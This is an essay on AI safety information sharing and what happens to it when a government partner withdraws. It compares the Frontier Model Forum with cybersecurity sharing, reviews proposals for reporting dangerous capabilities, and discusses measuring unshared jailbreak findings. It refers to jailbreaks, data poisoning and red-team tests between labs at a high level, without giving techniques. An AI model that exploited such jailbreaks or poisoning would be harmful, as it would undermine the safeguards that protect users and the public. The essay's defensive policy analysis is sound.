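AI safety information sharing is less fragile than cybersecurity sharing when a government leaves, because it involves fewer parties. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members. If an agency closes, they can keep talking by phone, and each will notice if another stops contributing, whereas nobody notices when one town among thousands stops.

The Frontier Model Forum's small membership also makes sharing more fragile when a company leaves. Its six members form 15 possible pairs, and losing one member removes a third of those pairs. The towns that left MS-ISAC probably had little to report, but a departing AI developer would take with it most of what anyone knows about its models. According to its *Progress Update*, the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would make it less dependent on each member.

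AI developers can pay for information sharing more easily than the local governments in MS-ISAC could, so a lack of money is less likely to end it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) estimates that an office handling 100 to 1,000 reports of dangerous capabilities a year would cost about $8 million, including $6 million for 15 staff. Split among six Forum members, that is about $1.3 million each, which companies of this size could easily afford. The exceptions are small labs and university groups, some of which build biological design tools that could be dangerous.

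### Rivals and attackers

A county loses little by admitting that hackers got in, because it doesn't compete for customers as AI developers do. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing stock market listings that could set records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Reporting a failed safeguard would embarrass a company at any time, but it could cost the company far more just before it sells shares.

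Because AI developers are rivals, antitrust law also affects their decisions about sharing information. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from working together, even if their fears are unfounded. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognizing that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. The guidelines were general and offered AI developers no special protection, but dropping them was also a small government withdrawal.

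Rivalry makes AI sharing more fragile in principle, but it hasn't stopped the largest developers from sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic exchange findings through the Forum, and in the summer of 2025 they tested each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

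Legal doubts may matter more for other subjects, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing antitrust safe harbors don't necessarily cover information about these attacks, and recommends that DHS create a safe harbor for sharing it.

Some AI findings are also unusually valuable to attackers. A hacker can use a working jailbreak immediately, but gains almost nothing from a list of internet addresses that other hackers have used. O'Brien and colleagues say that defenders can get ahead of a dangerous capability only if hostile actors don't know about it or can't get a model that has it. The recipient therefore needs very good security. Few private bodies could replace a government that has it, so AI sharing is more vulnerable than cybersecurity sharing to a government's withdrawal.

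### Findings without a patch

Anthropic needed no government help to get the Firefox flaws fixed, because Mozilla could ship the repairs itself. But a dangerous capability often requires action by people with no connection to the AI developer.

O'Brien and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI tool that designs viruses. Companies that make DNA to order generally screen orders for similarities to known dangerous sequences. The tool can design proteins that do the same harm but look different, so the screening misses them. The tool's developer can restrict who uses it, but only the DNA companies can change how they screen orders. In the example, government agencies bring them together with researchers to develop a better method.

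If no agency does that, the developer's report may achieve nothing, and F, the value of the fix, falls close to zero. Government withdrawal would therefore do more damage here than to the sharing of software flaws. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 are an intermediate case, because replacement methods already exist but thousands of organizations still have to adopt them.

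### Findings that only a government can judge

Outsiders can check some alarming results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish both because neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered the keys, whereas checking the AES result required experts, who didn't need security clearances.

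Weapons differ from cybersecurity because the relevant facts may be classified. If a model describes how to build a nuclear device, its developer may be unable to tell whether the description is right. Testing the answer could also be a crime. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets might break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act.

Telling someone else may also be illegal, and this difference from cybersecurity makes AI information sharing more fragile than any other does. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that export control laws forbid companies from sharing information that could help spread sensitive weapons technology. A lab that sends such a finding to the wrong party risks civil and criminal penalties, so staying silent can be safer. If the government withdrew, the lab might have nobody to tell it whether the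 finding was serious and nobody it could lawfully warn.

However, more than one agency may be able to judge a finding. CAISI's testers found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models is too strong. Foreign governments also have expertise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the cryptographic weaknesses, and that the center's chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid. UK AISI could receive some findings if CAISI stopped receiving them. But export controls restrict what American companies can send abroad, and Hersman says that most other countries know far less than the United States and Britain.

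Anyone relying on the cybersecurity evidence will therefore probably overestimate how much a government's withdrawal would reduce the exchange of jailbreaks among large developers, and underestimate the danger of withdrawal for findings about weapons.

### Three systems that rely on government

Three proposals would give governments a central role in receiving AI findings. None was designed mainly to keep working if the government withdrew, but it is now reasonable to judge them by whether they would.

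Drawing on interviews with 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues propose an early-warning office in government. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to the office, which would sort the reports and send them to whoever could respond. If a developer discovered halfway through training that its model could attack power grids, the office would alert CISA. CISA would verify the result, the developer would tighten its security, and agencies would use the model to find and fix weaknesses before an enemy had a similar one.

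Much of what the plan relied on has since changed. When the plan was written, a 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the four bodies suggested to host the coordinator, CISA and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), have also changed since 2024. One argument for CISA was that DHS could exempt advisory groups from open-meeting rules, but nine months after the proposal came out, DHS closed CIPAC, which had relied on that power.

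O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to establish the reporting system in law, which would have made it harder to abolish. They also suggested two fallbacks. One is a private coordinator, modeled on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which could start without a new law and might hire more easily. But CERT has relied on government sponsorship, so a similar coordinator would need other funding to be independent of the government. The other is a contract in which an agency promises to protect a developer's information and use it only for agreed purposes. The contract should also specify what happens to the information if the agency closes.

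In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report risks and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive each other's reports only if they contributed their own. If the government withdrew, developers could keep reporting to the other recipients, and this rule would still discourage free riding.

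Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. In the hypothetical hospital case with the higher legal risk, the developer saved $70,000 by keeping quiet, so the threat of losing a deposit larger than that would change its decision. But this would only work if someone found out that the developer had kept quiet. The proposal also doesn't say who would hold the money.

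The two 2024 proposals disagree about commercial secrets. Kolt and colleagues would give governments details of a model's architecture, data and training, while O'Brien and colleagues would leave these out of reports. Leaving them out is safer if the government might withdraw, because developers could send the same report to a private body without revealing how they built the model. But officials would know less about future models.

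Hersman, who once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a threat fusion center where companies and intelligence agencies would combine what they know about the misuse of AI, starting with biological threats. Companies would supply test results and suspicious patterns of use, and agencies would supply intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do. She wants strict limits on using the companies' information to punish them.

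Hersman's example of what goes wrong without such a center is the government's order of June 12, 2026, which forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak that prompted the order was narrow, and it restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. A shared center might have helped them agree on the facts, but they might still have disagreed about how to respond.

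Hersman somewhat overstates the problem when she says that existing bodies can't provide the necessary classified computers, cleared staff and legal powers, because CAISI already supports testing in classified environments. But she's right that private groups can't replace them. Companies could keep paying their own experts if the government left, but those experts would lose access to the intelligence. The center could reduce the loss by regularly issuing unclassified summaries, which companies could keep.

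| | O'Brien and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues | Hersman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another recipient if the government leaves | Private coordinator, as a fallback | Other developers and independent experts | None for classified material |
| Protected funding | No, Congress would pay about $8 million a year | No | No, government and companies would share costs |
| Basis in statute | Recommended | Optional | Not required, though export rules may need new law |
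| What would probably remain | Little, unless the private coordinator already existed | Exchange of risks and safeguards | Unclassified summaries |

Kolt and colleagues' proposal would best survive a government partner's withdrawal, but it is also the vaguest about who would run it. Hersman would rather set up an imperfect arrangement quickly than wait for new laws and large budgets. She may be right about the urgency, but officials could close a center created that way as easily as they closed CIPAC.

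Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, however, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. That advice serves his organization's interests, but it is sensible for jailbreaks, which companies already share with each other. A government is needed for classified intelligence, security clearances and exemptions from export law, but not for collecting reports or removing company names from them. A private body could do that routine work from the start and pass on only what officials need to see, so the work would continue if the government withdrew.

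### Measuring what companies don't share

Outsiders cannot see the findings a company keeps to itself, and they may not see the ones it shares either. The cryptographic weaknesses, for example, stayed out of public view for months. An outsider counting public disclosures in October 2026 would have found none, though two companies had already told the government.

There is also no good baseline for measuring changes in AI information sharing. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that no specialized, trusted forum existed for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The Forum has since created one, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Without counts from before and after March 2025, nobody can show whether sharing rose or fell.

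Even good counts of shared findings could mislead, because better models produce more findings. Suppose developers make 100 serious findings one year and share half of them. After a government partner leaves, they make 400 and share a fifth. Shared findings rise from 50 to 80, which looks like progress, but unshared findings rise from 50 to 320.

| Observable sign | Tempting conclusion | How it could mislead |
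|---|---|---|
| An agency receives more reports | Companies are sharing more | They may have found more and shared a smaller fraction |
| Model cards credit fewer government findings | Companies are giving testers less access | Officials may have asked for secrecy |
| A jailbreak still works on rivals' models after one company fixes it | The company didn't warn them | They may have known but been unable to fix it |
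| An investigation finds that a company knew of a danger early | Companies routinely hide dangers | Investigators mostly study cases that went wrong |
| Nobody reports an ability that public trends predict | Companies are hiding it | The prediction may be wrong |

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) stresses that incident reporting and information sharing serve different purposes. A rise in the reports that companies must file with California by law therefore wouldn't show that developers were warning each other more often.

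Outsiders can sometimes use public trends to estimate when a capability will arrive, even if companies say nothing, though they can't tell from the trends which model has it. Meserole describes researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a difficult software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%.

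The overlap between companies' findings might reveal more. Suppose one company lists 40 jailbreaks that work on a widely used open model, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second company found 30% of the first company's jailbreaks, so it may have found about 30% of all those that exist:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different jailbreaks, so about 42 are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the companies search independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. If both mostly try the same well-known tricks, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method also can't distinguish jailbreaks that a company kept secret from those that nobody found.

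Only someone with access to a company's internal records could make that distinction. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could pick 50 serious findings at random and check how many the company had shared with anyone who could act on them. If the company had shared 30, the true rate would probably be between about 46% and 74%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess. The evaluators could publish the rate without describing any of the findings, and repeat the check after a government partner left. The check would miss any finding that the company's staff never wrote down.
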